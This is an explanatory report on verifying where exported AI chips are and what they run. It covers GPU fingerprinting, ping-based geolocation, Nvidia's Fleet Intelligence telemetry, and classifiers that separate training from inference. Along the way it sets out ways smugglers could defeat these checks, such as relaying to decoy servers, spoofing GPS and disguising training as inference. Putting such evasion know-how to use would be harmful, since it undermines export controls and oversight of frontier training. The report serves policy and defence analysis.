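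Someone with physical access to a chip and highly specialized tools might be able to extract its private key. Nertney and Mandakolathur list sophisticated physical attacks among the threats that Nvidia's confidential computing does not cover. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose a way to identify chips without relying on a key.

Manufacturing leaves tiny differences between chips of the same model, and a suitable program can turn those differences into a fingerprint. Under the proposal, someone would run the program on every chip before its sale and record each fingerprint. Later, a landmark server would send a chip a request to run the program again. The server would compare the new fingerprint with the recorded one and measure how long the response took.

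If each chip had only one fingerprint, its owner could save a copy and send that instead. The server therefore gives the program a different seed for each check, an unpredictable number that changes the result.

The program makes the GPU's processing units race to update a shared counter. On each unit, one thread (a single sequence of instructions) waits for a delay set by the seed, then reads the counter and adds one to it. The number it reads shows how many other threads reached the counter before it. The order varies from chip to chip, so the program repeats the race many times and combines the results into a fingerprint.

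Tee and Happel rented 24 H200 GPUs through the cloud provider Vast.ai. They ran the program ten times on each GPU with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs lasting about 2.9 seconds each. For each GPU and seed, they used eight runs as recorded fingerprints and the other two as later checks. They matched each check to the most similar recorded fingerprint. A single check identified the correct GPU 98.8% of the time. Using the better match from a pair of checks raised this to 100%, the basis for the paper's claim of "up to 100%" accuracy.

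This result is encouraging because the GPUs were all the same model, but the test included only 24 of them. If single checks were just as accurate on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, they would still misidentify about 1,200. The error rate would probably be higher, because each GPU would have many more similar GPUs to be confused with. The 100% result also has a 95% confidence interval that extends down to 98.5%. Bitdefender's *Researchers discover how to use GPU based fingerprinting for user tracking* reports a much larger test, on 2,550 devices, of DrawnApart, an earlier fingerprinting technique that other researchers developed to show how websites could track visitors.

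The accuracy test was also easier than the real task because the right GPU was always among the 24 recorded ones, so the test only had to pick the closest match. A real system would have to recognize unregistered decoys, which requires a cutoff for how much two fingerprints can differ and still count as the same GPU. Fingerprints from the same GPU were usually similar but occasionally varied a lot, so a strict cutoff would reject some genuine chips and a loose one might accept decoys.

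Timing could be a more serious problem. A 1% variation in the program's running time would be 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a distance of 2,900 kilometers. A decoy in Kuala Lumpur could then forward the seed to the real GPU in Shenzhen and return the correct fingerprint without a noticeable delay. An owner might also gain time by overclocking the GPU (running it faster than its normal speed) or by making the program more efficient. Tee and Happel recognize both dangers and do not claim to have solved them.

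Registration could also be slow. Each check needs a new seed, and somebody has to record the fingerprint for that seed in advance. At eight runs per seed, as in the test, preparing for one check a day over five years would occupy each GPU for about 12 hours before its sale. Chips already in use would have to go through the same process, with their owners' cooperation.

It is also unclear whether a chip's fingerprint stays the same after the chip has been shipped, restarted, heated or used for years. No one has ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to predict its fingerprint. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs and keeping some secret, so that an attacker who has defeated the known ones could still face a new one at the next check.

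*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) offers some further evidence on stability. Alpay and Alpay timed how long each processing unit in a GPU takes to reach different parts of its memory, and the pattern barely changed on an RTX 5090 running at full load for six hours. They also report 100% accuracy in telling an RTX 5090 from an RTX PRO 6000. These products have different numbers of processing units, so the result does not show that the method could distinguish two H200s. The method could still help expose an owner who had substituted a different model, because the V100, H200 and B200 each produced a distinct pattern.

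Alpay and Alpay argue that combining the fingerprint with network timing would defeat a decoy that relays messages. However, when they located a B200, they timed replies from the server's network port, not from the GPU, so the timing located the server but not necessarily the GPU. They consider the manufacturer's attestation stronger wherever a chip supports it, and present their method mainly for rented GPUs where customers can't access attestation.

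## Measuring where the chip is

Timing a chip's signed reply to a landmark server places the chip within a circle on a map, often hundreds of kilometers across. In their report for IAPS, Brass and Aarne recommend this method over GPS, which can place a device within a few meters but can be spoofed for a couple of hundred dollars.

### Why GPS and internet addresses are not enough

A GPS receiver calculates its position using radio signals from satellites. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data center, as AI Frontiers notes, and metal and radio interference make reception worse inside. An owner could put an antenna on the roof and run a cable down to the servers. Officials would then know where the antenna was but would have to trust that the owner had connected it to the right machines.

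Forgery is the bigger problem, because civilian GPS signals are unencrypted and anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. Brass and Aarne cite researchers who developed such an attack for about $200, and a University of Texas at Austin team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting anything. The owner of a smuggled GPU would have an easier job, because they control the building and every signal the receiver can pick up. The chip would calculate a false position and sign it with its genuine key, so the report would pass every cryptographic check.

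Some satellite signals are harder to imitate. Military GPS is encrypted, but civilian chips can't use it, and Brass and Aarne warn that an attacker might be able to record even encrypted signals and replay them elsewhere. Receivers that resist forgery need extra parts, such as several antennas, and an AI chip has little room for them. The anonymous IAPS follow-up describes Galileo, the European satellite system, as more promising because receivers can authenticate some of its signals. It suggests using these signals as a supplement for data centers near a restricted country. The data centers' owners would have to agree to install antennas.

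An internet (IP) address is even easier to fake. Databases match addresses to places, but a virtual private network (VPN) or other proxy can make traffic from Shenzhen appear to come from Kuala Lumpur. Gambling sites and streaming services have dealt with this for years, and Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot developed a delay-based location check partly for such businesses. Their abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Determining Physical Location on the Internet* (2016), lists false GPS coordinates and borrowed IP addresses as the usual ways around older methods. Phone companies locate handsets from nearby cell towers, typically to within 50 to 500 meters in cities. Locating chips this way would require an antenna on each chip, and the method relies on protocols that attackers have exploited for years.

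All these methods depend on something the owner controls, either the radio signals that reach the chip or the address its traffic seems to come from. When location is measured by delay instead, the landmark server can do all the timing on its own clock. The owner can still slow a reply down, for instance by sending it over a longer route, and a private line may be faster than the public internet, but no reply can travel faster than light.

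### From a reply time to a distance

Light covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond in a vacuum and about 200 in optical fiber. The challenge has to reach the chip and the reply has to come back, so the chip can be no farther away than half the distance light could cover in the measured time:

*D = v × RTT ÷ 2*

Here *D* is the maximum distance between the chip and the landmark, *v* is the speed of light in fiber or in a vacuum, and *RTT* is the round-trip time. Each millisecond of round-trip time adds 100 kilometers to the possible distance at fiber speed, or 150 kilometers at vacuum speed.

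Suppose a company declares that a GPU is in Johor, at the southern end of peninsular Malaysia, and the GPU answers a landmark server in Singapore in 5 milliseconds. If the signal travels at fiber speed, the GPU must be within 500 kilometers of Singapore, an area that includes much of peninsular Malaysia and part of Sumatra. At vacuum speed, the limit grows to 750 kilometers and the area reaches southern Thailand. Hainan, China's southern island province, is about 2,000 kilometers away. A reply from there would take at least about 20 milliseconds through fiber, and at least about 13 even at vacuum speed. The 5-millisecond reply therefore shows that the GPU is not in Hainan or anywhere in mainland China.

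A response within 5 milliseconds does not show that the GPU is in Johor, because a GPU across the narrow strait in Singapore could easily respond as quickly. The company would have passed the check even if it had declared Johor and installed the GPU in Singapore.

The formula gives only a maximum distance. A chip in the next room could take 40 milliseconds to answer because of a congested network, and the formula would show only that it is within 4,000 kilometers. A slow reply therefore means that officials can't rule out China, but it isn't evidence that the chip is there. Brass and Aarne suggest setting a time limit for each landmark and treating any chip that exceeds it as possibly being in a restricted place.

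That limit depends on how close the restricted place is to the landmark. The table applies the formula to four pairs of places. A reply faster than the limit shows that the chip is nearer to the landmark than the place in the second column is.

| Landmark | Place to rule out | Distance | Time limit at fiber speed | Time limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13.3 ms |
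| Osaka | Shanghai, China | 1,360 km | 13.6 ms | 9.1 ms |
| Seoul | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |

An honest owner in Singapore has more than enough time to respond, even with a mediocre connection. In Gdansk, the message has to reach the chip and come back with a signature within a millisecond, and current GPUs may take much longer than that just to sign.

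Halving the round-trip time gives a valid maximum distance even if messages travel faster in one direction than the other, as often happens on the internet because the reply may take a different route. A message to a chip 500 kilometers away needs at least 2.5 milliseconds to travel through fiber at the speed of light, and so does the reply, however unequal the rest of the delay is. The difference between the two directions does matter when estimating the chip's actual distance, and the IAPS follow-up points to Abdou and colleagues' work as a way to correct for it.

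### Using several landmarks

If several landmarks time the same chip, the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. If a second landmark in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers from Singapore, also got a reply from the Johor GPU in 5 milliseconds, the overlap would be about 38% smaller than either circle. One closer landmark would help much more. A server in Johor that got a reply within 1 millisecond would place the chip within 100 kilometers, in a circle with 96% less area than either of the larger ones.

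Overlapping circles are the most cautious method because they exclude only places where the chip can't be. Other methods give a more precise answer but accept some risk of error. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes one that uses past measurements to estimate how likely each location is given the delay for each landmark, then picks the location that best fits all the landmarks. Another starts from the owner's declared location and calculates how far away the chip could be in each direction. This suits a system with a chip registry, where officials already have an address to check.

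The placement of landmarks matters as much as their number. Brass and Aarne think several landmarks per continent or region would be enough to show that a chip in North or South America, Africa, Australia or Western Europe is not in a restricted country, because the restricted countries are so far away. East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia and Eastern Europe might need one landmark for each major city. Brass and Aarne estimate that several dozen would cover the world for this purpose. The IAPS follow-up proposes adding landmarks in countries that legally import many AI chips, and calls for especially dense coverage in Taiwan and South Korea.

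The follow-up also recommends data centers that connect directly to ordinary internet providers, ideally the ones that serve the chips' owners, and warns that some cloud companies' private networks add delay. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* describes a simple experiment that shows how much response times can depend on the cloud provider. In September 2024, its author sent requests from the Fraser Valley in British Columbia to Amazon's and Microsoft's nearest cloud regions and timed the replies. Both companies had a region just across the border in Washington State, but Amazon's replies were several times faster overall.

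### Turning delay into a realistic distance

The speed of light gives a maximum distance that is certain but usually much too large. A landmark can get a tighter limit by pinging other landmarks at known distances to measure how long messages take in its region. It then plots distance against delay. The IAPS follow-up proposes drawing a curve above about 95% of the points. When a chip replies, the landmark uses the curve to convert the delay into a maximum distance.

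Suppose 95% of the servers that answer a landmark in 12 milliseconds are within 700 kilometers of it. The landmark's estimate for a chip that answers in 12 milliseconds would then be 700 kilometers or less, although light in fiber could make the round trip to a chip 1,200 kilometers away in that time. The smaller circle might exclude a restricted country that the larger one touched.

The calibrated curve is less reliable than the speed-of-light limit. About one in 20 of the measurements used to draw it came from servers farther away than it allows, so officials should expect a similar error rate even when nobody is cheating. The curve also describes ordinary connections, and a smuggler might pay for a faster one that makes a chip appear closer than it is. A calibrated distance is good evidence for deciding which chips to investigate first, but officials who need proof that a chip is not in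 China should use the speed-of-light limit.

Landmarks have to recalibrate regularly because networks change. A new undersea cable could shorten delays across a whole region, and last year's curve would then underestimate the distance from landmarks to chips.

Each landmark also pings a chip several times, typically 20, and keeps only the fastest reply, because nearly all the noise in a network adds time. A message may wait behind other traffic or take a detour, but it cannot arrive sooner than the distance allows. If four replies take 5, 6, 9 and 41 milliseconds, the fastest proves that the chip is within 500 kilometers, while their average of about 15 milliseconds would only put it within 1,500.

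A fast reply can therefore clear a chip of suspicion within seconds, but a slow one proves little until somebody repeats the test. The follow-up recommends comparing measurements over hours or days and reporting a chip only if the suspicious readings persist. Waiting is reasonable for catching smugglers, and it protects honest owners from being reported because of temporary network problems. An official who feared a dangerous training run would have to decide whether to act sooner on weaker evidence.

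### Why honest chips look farther away

Internet traffic seldom follows the shortest path. Providers send it over their own cables or through partners, and either route can be much longer. Brass and Aarne describe a message from Moscow to a server in New York that went through St. Petersburg, Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki. The direct distance is about 7,500 kilometers, but the message traveled 11,050.

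Some routes are much worse, such as Seoul to Shanghai, where the average round trip took about 356 milliseconds in the data Brass and Aarne used. That is slightly longer than the average between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times farther from Seoul than Shanghai is. In 356 milliseconds, a signal traveling at fiber speed could reach a point 35,600 kilometers away and return. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart, so the measurement would not rule out any location.

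Officials need chips in permitted countries to respond quickly enough to show that they are there. A slow route out of China doesn't undermine the system, because officials don't need a good estimate of where in China a smuggled chip is. But the follow-up warns that in countries with less developed networks, providers sometimes send domestic traffic abroad and back, so a chip could look far away from a landmark in the same city.

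This problem is worse if the check assumes that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum rather than in fiber. Vacuum speed is the safer assumption, because a determined owner might send replies by radio or laser links, which can be faster than fiber, but it gives an honest chip a third less time to answer. After some experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne thought that chips close to a landmark would quite often fail a check at vacuum speed, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases". This was an informal impression, and the true rate would depend on where the operator placed the landmarks. If their estimate is even roughly right, most of the owners that a strict system reported to officials would be honest.

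Closer landmarks are the most direct remedy because they leave more room for delay. Officials could also test chips against both speeds. A chip that passes at vacuum speed needs no more attention. One that passes only at fiber speed is probably fine, unless its owner has the money and motive to build a faster link.

### What the tests have shown

Brass and Aarne illustrated the method with a case study of Japan and China. They used public measurements of ping times between cities and imagined two chips, both sold to a Japanese company. The first is in a data center in central Tokyo. A message between the chip and the nearest landmark, in Osaka, takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. A signal in fiber can travel 933 kilometers in that time, so the chip must be within that distance of Osaka, which rules out China. Part of North Korea is within range, but Brass and Aarne consider it extremely unlikely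 that a chip there could reach Osaka in under 5 milliseconds, because the country's network is so isolated.

The Japanese company has resold the second chip to a restricted Chinese firm, which runs it in Shanghai. Messages between the chip and Osaka take 24.24 milliseconds each way, so the chip could be up to 4,848 kilometers from Osaka. Officials could not rule out that it is in China and would need to investigate.

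The two readings are far enough apart that officials could hardly confuse them. But in the case study, the method has little margin, even in a country with excellent networks. If signals are assumed to travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, the Tokyo chip could be up to 1,400 kilometers from Osaka, just far enough to be in Shanghai. Under the stricter test, a chip that really was in central Tokyo would fail. A landmark in Tokyo would solve the problem, but Brass and Aarne deliberately left one out to make the example work. They used average delays between data centers, so the case study did not involve a GPU or an owner trying to cheat.

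Researchers have tested the method more thoroughly with two academic systems, though on ordinary internet-connected machines. One is VerLoc, which Kohls and Diaz designed for decentralized networks and published in 2022. According to the IAPS follow-up, VerLoc located machines in Europe with a median error under 100 kilometers, using 80 landmarks drawn from a network of 3,500 nodes.

Sheng, Sevani and colleagues built the other, *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), short for "Byzantine fortified trigonometric proof of location". In computing, a Byzantine participant may lie or fail in any way, and the system is meant to stay accurate even if some of its landmarks do so. It works worldwide but concentrates on the United States, where it used 450 landmarks, according to the follow-up. It located internet addresses to within 100 kilometers "for a large fraction of the area". A smuggler could choose to operate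 in the rest of the area, where it was less accurate.

The demonstration closest to the real task used an Nvidia H100. The fullest account is in *The Chip Security Act* (2025), an article by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. It attributes the prototype to an unnamed "small team of data center security experts". The team combined the H100's confidential computing features with timed pings, using only publicly available software. It described itself as a few generalist engineers who had worked on the project for a few weeks. Transformer reports that the team's landmark servers ran on Google Cloud Run, which runs customers' programs in Google's data centers.

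The prototype is good evidence that the method needs no new hardware and that setting up landmarks can be as simple as renting space from a cloud company. It is much weaker evidence that the method is accurate, because the Foundation gives no measured error for the H100 and does not say whether the team timed the GPU's own signature or only a reply from its host processor. Avellar and Grunewald call the prototype a "rudimentary version" of the approach.

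Nvidia has since developed its own version, which times messages between a customer's GPUs and Nvidia's servers. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, citing Reuters, reports that it can indicate which country a chip is in, about as accurately as other internet-based location services. Most officials will probably encounter this version, since Nvidia already requires foreign neoclouds to show where their chips are. Without a published error rate, they should not assume that it can locate a chip more precisely than by country.

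### Why the published accuracy figures differ

Advocates and researchers put the error in a chip's estimated location at anywhere from under 10 kilometers to about 100. Brass and Aarne give a range of roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers across different algorithms. Most of the difference comes from how many landmarks a system has and how close they are to the chip.

The figure of under 10 kilometers is a median error from Ma and colleagues (2023), whom Brass and Aarne cite. It was achieved with what Brass and Aarne call excellent landmark distribution and coverage, meaning that a government has put servers all around the chip. The method is unlikely to be as accurate in a country with one or two landmarks.

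The Foundation for American Innovation gives a median of about 60 miles without naming a test. That is 97 kilometers, so it may be the academic studies' 100 kilometers converted into miles. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the CAIS Action Fund, another group campaigning for the bill, gives about 50 miles (80 kilometers) and cites no source. Neither figure should count as separate evidence.

A median also doesn't show how large the errors get in the less accurate half of results. The Foundation for American Innovation calls a median of 60 miles (about 97 kilometers) precise enough for "near perfect country-level accuracy". That is plausible for a chip in the middle of Australia, but it can't be true of one in Gdansk, about 100 kilometers from Kaliningrad, or of one in Johor if its export license does not allow neighboring Singapore. Officials who want to rely on the method in a particular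 country need its error rate there, including how often it misses by several hundred kilometers.

### Identifying a country and identifying a building

Delay measurements can already show that many chips are not in China. If a chip replies quickly to a landmark far enough from the border, officials can rule out China without working out where the chip is. Brass and Aarne call this the anti-smuggling problem.

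Finding a chip without a prior idea of its location is much harder, and identifying the building it is in is harder still. A circle with a radius of 100 kilometers covers about 31,000 square kilometers, considerably more than the state of Johor. Even a radius of 10 kilometers leaves about 314 square kilometers, enough for many data centers. Brass and Aarne think detecting large clusters would be impractical if locations were uncertain by more than several kilometers, because chips in one cluster would look the same as chips spread across nearby data centers.

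Better timing may not be enough to tell nearby data centers apart. Two data centers 5 kilometers apart differ by at most 0.05 milliseconds in their round-trip time to the same landmark. A few extra kilometers of cable can cancel out that difference, as can a small variation in how long the GPU takes to sign. Even if a government put its own trusted server inside the declared data center and got a reply in 0.1 milliseconds, the chip could still be 10 kilometers away. To narrow that to 1 kilometer, the whole exchange, including the signature, would have to take no more than 0.01 milliseconds.

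Brass and Aarne suggest that a dense network of landmark servers might eventually verify which data center a chip is in, but such a network would need servers at several separate sites in each city of interest. Each server would also be another target for attackers, particularly in a country whose government wanted to hide the chips.

Other records can narrow a chip's location from a city to a street address. If a registry lists a building in Johor and the reply times fit Johor, officials have a specific place to visit, though the times would also fit a warehouse across town. The IAPS follow-up proposes tracing the route that a chip's messages take and asking internet providers about their networks. A provider that runs a cable to a data center will normally know where the cable ends. In an emergency over a training run, asking the provider could be the quickest way to find the building,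 if it is willing or legally required to answer.

### What it would cost

The method is cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. According to Transformer, which attributes the second estimate to IAPS, the network would need 100 to 500 servers, each costing roughly $25,000 a year.

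Avellar and Grunewald credit these costs to Brass and Aarne, who had estimated a much lower total of less than $1 million to set up a system and maintain it for several years. Brass and Aarne assumed several dozen landmarks, each costing $1,500 to $3,000 to install and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run, and called the calculation "extremely tentative". At those rates, 40 landmarks would cost $300,000 to $900,000 over three years.

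The two estimates describe different systems. A few dozen landmarks might be enough to show that most chips are not in a restricted country. Locating chips accurately across the world takes more, and AI Frontiers reports that earlier research achieved good accuracy with fewer than 500. A government that wanted to narrow a chip's location to one part of a city would probably have to pay at least the higher estimate, since ten landmarks in each of 50 cities would require 500. The number of servers doesn't explain why Transformer's figure per server is about four to twelve times Brass and Aarne's running cost, and neither source breaks down its figure in enough detail to explain the difference.

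Even at the high estimate, the network would cost little compared with the value of the chips being smuggled. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Two years of the most expensive network would cost $25 million, or about $56 for each of those chips. The CAIS Action Fund values 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024 at $5 billion to $7 billion, which is at least $35,000 each. Catching a small fraction of the smuggled chips would therefore justify the network's cost.

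The firmware may not take long either. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate of as little as six months for a systematic rollout, and James Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers that he didn't think it would be much work for Nvidia. Both were talking about a basic system in which chips respond to pings. A check near a border would need faster and more consistent signing, which could take longer to develop.

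These estimates cover the servers and software but not the people who would investigate chips that fail the check. If 100,000 exported chips each had a 5% chance of a misleading result, about 5,000 would need a second look. Repeated pings would clear many of them at almost no cost, but somebody would have to visit some of the rest. *Tracking AI Chips*, a report by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank, recommends a ping-based system supported by a small number of inspections. According to the summary on CSET's *export controls* page, these are the two best ways to verify a chip's location, and pings are more cost-effective.

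## Reporting what the chip is doing

A signed reply to a landmark server shows that a chip has power and a network connection, but not that it is training a model. An idle GPU, one answering chatbot users and one training a frontier model could all pass the same location check. Officials would need telemetry to tell them apart, and the most likely source for exported chips is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence.

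### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence depends on an agent, a program that the operator installs on each server. According to Nvidia's *Architecture* page, readings pass from the GPU's driver through Nvidia's monitoring software to the agent, which can then send them to Nvidia. All of this software runs on the operator's server, so every reading passes through that server before Nvidia receives it.

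Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists what the agent collects. Some items identify the machine, such as its GPU models, serial numbers, firmware versions and public IP address. Others change from minute to minute, including each GPU's clock speed, temperature, power draw, total energy use and memory in use, the share of time that different circuits were active, and the number of bytes the GPU sent and received. The agent collects only data about the machine and its condition, so officials could not use it to read a customer's code or find out which customer had rented a GPU.

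By default, the agent sends its measurements every minute, updates its hardware inventory every hour and runs attestation every 24 hours, according to Nvidia's *Configuration* page. The operator can change all three intervals. Measurements can go out as often as once a second or as rarely as once a day, and attestation can run every five minutes. In an emergency, a cooperative operator could provide much more recent evidence by editing a settings file and restarting the agent.

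Under Nvidia's installation instructions, the data goes to one of the company's servers by default. A newly enrolled machine appears in the operator's online dashboard within one to five minutes, and the service keeps its data for 365 days unless the operator chooses another period, according to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*. Nvidia's *Cross-Organizational Data Sharing* explains how a customer can let another organization, such as its cloud provider, see the data.

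The service also reports where each machine is. Nvidia's *Get inventory report* shows that a machine's record can include a city, region, country, latitude and longitude, but it doesn't explain how Nvidia determines them. Nvidia may use the timed messages that Reuters described, though the release notes for versions 1.1 to 1.9 mention no delay-based check. It could also infer the location from the machine's public IP address, which is in the same record.

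The name of a machine's "compute zone", a group of machines at the same site, could also mislead officials. Under Nvidia's enrollment instructions, the operator supplies this name, and could enter "Johor" for a server in Shenzhen. Since a VPN can also disguise an IP address, officials would need to ask Nvidia which method produced a given location before relying on it. The coordinates can look more precise than they are. The sample record gives them to four decimal places, or about 11 meters, while delay measurements are usually uncertain by many kilometers.

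Operators can download the inventory with Nvidia's digital signature. The signature proves that the file came from Nvidia and that nobody has altered it since. It doesn't prove that the readings were true when Nvidia received them, because the GPU signs only its attestation report, not its power or activity readings.

### From an optional tool to a requirement

Nvidia announced the service in December 2025 as an optional product for finding overheating, failing parts and wasted power. Customers would install the agent themselves, and it would be able to read data but not change how a GPU worked. After trials with customers including the cloud companies Lambda and IREN, Nvidia released the service free to all its data center customers in May 2026. It initially monitored only Hopper and newer GPUs, but Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes show that version 1.4 added some older models,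 including the A100 and L40S.

On November 30, 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the service, as Martin reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). The company presented this as a way to combat smuggling and said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery. It gave no start date, so some foreign neoclouds may not be reporting yet.

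Nvidia says the service monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. That would be enough for a frontier training run if they were all in one cluster, but they belong to many customers. Tavenner cites an estimate that roughly four times as many chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 alone.

The requirement is also limited to foreign companies that rent out GPUs. It would not cover an American cloud company's data center in Malaysia, a foreign AI developer that uses its own chips, or any cluster in the United States.

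Export licensing could lead more buyers to use Fleet Intelligence. BIS's November rules on remote access to American chips require a license to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, which supplies servers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would promise to use Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval. If BIS counted such promises in an applicant's favor, buyers who are not neoclouds would have a reason to adopt the service too.

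### What the readings can suggest

Training and inference (running a finished model to produce answers) use the same chips somewhat differently. In a large training run, thousands of GPUs adjust the weights together and exchange results at every step. In inference, the weights stay fixed, and separate groups of GPUs can serve different users.

The table compares typical patterns. Tensor cores are the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI work.

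| Reading | Training a large model | Inference for users | Why the two can look alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor core activity | High for much of the time | Often lower, because generating text can keep memory busier than the tensor cores | Serving many users at once keeps the tensor cores busy too |
| Power draw | High for weeks | Often follows users' daily habits | An operator can fill quiet hours with other inference work |
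| Memory in use | Weights, plus the data needed to update them | Weights, plus temporary data for each conversation | Both can fill the memory |
| Traffic between nearby GPUs | Heavy, in regular bursts | Heavy if the model is too big for one GPU | Large models need several GPUs for either job |
| Traffic between servers | Heavy across the cluster | Usually within smaller groups | Some very large models also run across several servers |

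Fleet Intelligence supplies the first three readings and part of the fourth. It also separates tensor core activity by number type. Nvidia associates integer activity with inference on compressed models and double-precision activity with scientific computing, so a cluster that mostly used double precision would probably be running something like a climate simulation. Half-precision activity is less informative because it occurs in both training and inference.

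The biggest gap is traffic between servers, which would help show whether 10,000 servers were working on one job or 10,000 separate ones. Fleet Intelligence counts the bytes that cross NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs in the same server or rack. According to Nvidia's *fleet-intelligence-agent* (2026), the agent also monitors InfiniBand, a type of network that often joins servers in a cluster, but the list of collected data has no count of the bytes crossing that network. The agent counts what each GPU sends over PCIe, the connection to the rest of its server. Some of that data may be on its way to other servers, but the counter doesn't record its destination.

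Officials might still recognize a single large job by its interruptions. When one GPU fails during a large training run, the others often have to stop and restart from a saved version of the model. If 20,000 GPUs went idle in the same minute and resumed together half an hour later, they would probably be working on the same job. One reading a minute would be enough to detect this. A power failure could produce a similar pattern, but it would usually interrupt the telemetry as well.

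Cloud companies divide machines among customers with virtualization, software that makes one computer behave like several. A GPU that seems busy all day may therefore have worked for more than one customer. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that virtualization hides low-level readings and can prevent an outsider from attributing computation to a particular user.

### Experiments on telling training from inference

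Fleet Intelligence normally sends one set of readings a minute. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers recorded an Nvidia H200's power draw ten million times a second with a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in the current through a cable. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models with publicly available weights and 25 programs unrelated to AI.

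A classifier trained on these recordings sorted the jobs into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. The researchers tested it on models that were not in its training data. It also scored 0.955 out of 1 on a measure that gives the three categories equal weight, which suggests that its accuracy didn't come merely from getting the most common category right.

Training was especially recognizable from the optimizer update, the moment in each step when the GPU changes the model's weights, which doesn't happen in ordinary inference. Most of the useful information about AI jobs was in fluctuations below about 20,000 cycles a second. A device has to take at least 40,000 readings a second to measure the fastest of these. Fleet Intelligence sends at most one a second, so officials can't expect 97% accuracy from its data.

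The researchers then tried to fool the classifier. They used four methods to disguise training programs as inference and made another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each method without having trained it on examples of that method. It caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the methods, but a smaller share for the fourth. An operator who wanted to hide a training run would need only one method that worked and could test many in private.

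The experiment also used only one GPU. In a frontier run, each GPU handles part of a much larger model and sometimes waits for data from the others, which could change its power pattern. The classifier's errors would not necessarily average out across a larger cluster. If it misclassified a random 3% of 100,000 GPUs, officials could ignore those 3,000 results. But if a training program looked like inference on one GPU, it would probably look like inference on every GPU that ran it.

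An outside observer can measure a GPU's power draw without relying on the operator's software, which could forge or replay readings. But someone would have to place a probe close to the GPU's power supply, and in another country that would normally require permission from the data center's operator or the local government.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is closer to what a service like Fleet Intelligence could do, because it uses readings that GPUs already provide. Its dataset covers 152 workloads, of which 93 are training, 40 inference and 19 unrelated to machine learning. The researchers disguised 59 of the training workloads as something else. This emphasis is sensible because a government would mainly need the classifier for operators who would not admit to training.

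Collecting more detailed software readings can greatly slow a GPU's work. WAVE, a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, identifies inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy from 24 measurements of each small program that the GPU runs. According to *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collecting these measurements adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so an hour's work would take 13 to 54 hours. An inspector might do this to a few GPUs for a short time, but no cloud company could do it continuously.

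Officials could make the problem easier by asking the operator to declare what each group of GPUs is doing. They would then only need to check whether the readings fit the declaration. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) takes this approach and cites a set of H200 recordings in which episodes of training interrupt declared inference. A false declaration would also give officials something specific to investigate, even if they could not tell what the GPUs were doing.

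Companies have reason to object to very detailed monitoring. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* cites earlier research showing that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable can reveal the structure of the neural network the GPU is running. One compromise would be to analyze the readings inside the data center and send out only the result, such as "training" or "inference". Officials would then have to trust the equipment that did the analysis.

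### Why reinforcement learning blurs the distinction

All these classifiers depend on training and inference being different activities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the developer's system scores the attempts and changes the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, even though its purpose is to train the model.

Suppose a developer uses 100,000 GPUs for reinforcement learning, with 80,000 generating attempts at tasks and 20,000 updating the weights. A perfect classifier would label 80% of the cluster as doing inference, so an official who counted only the chips labeled "training" would underestimate the run's computation by a factor of five. The two groups could be in different buildings, with the attempts sent to one site and the updated weights sent back to the other.

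Some developers may instead have the same GPUs alternate between producing attempts and updating the weights. If each GPU produced attempts for ten minutes and then updated the weights for two, a five-second check at a random moment would have about a one in six chance of catching an update. Twenty such checks would have a 97% chance of catching at least one update. Repeated checks don't help with GPUs that only produce attempts.

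How often the weights change would be a better clue. A company serving a finished model may keep the same weights for weeks, while GPUs producing attempts for reinforcement learning need updated weights regularly. Fleet Intelligence might record some of the resulting traffic, but it couldn't show that the data were weights.

The distinction also matters for writing rules. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* describes a proposed international agreement that would restrict training above certain amounts of computation while allowing inference. Such an agreement would have to specify whether inference done for reinforcement learning counts toward the limit. If it didn't count, a developer could do much of the work of improving a model outside the limit.

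### Estimating the size of a run

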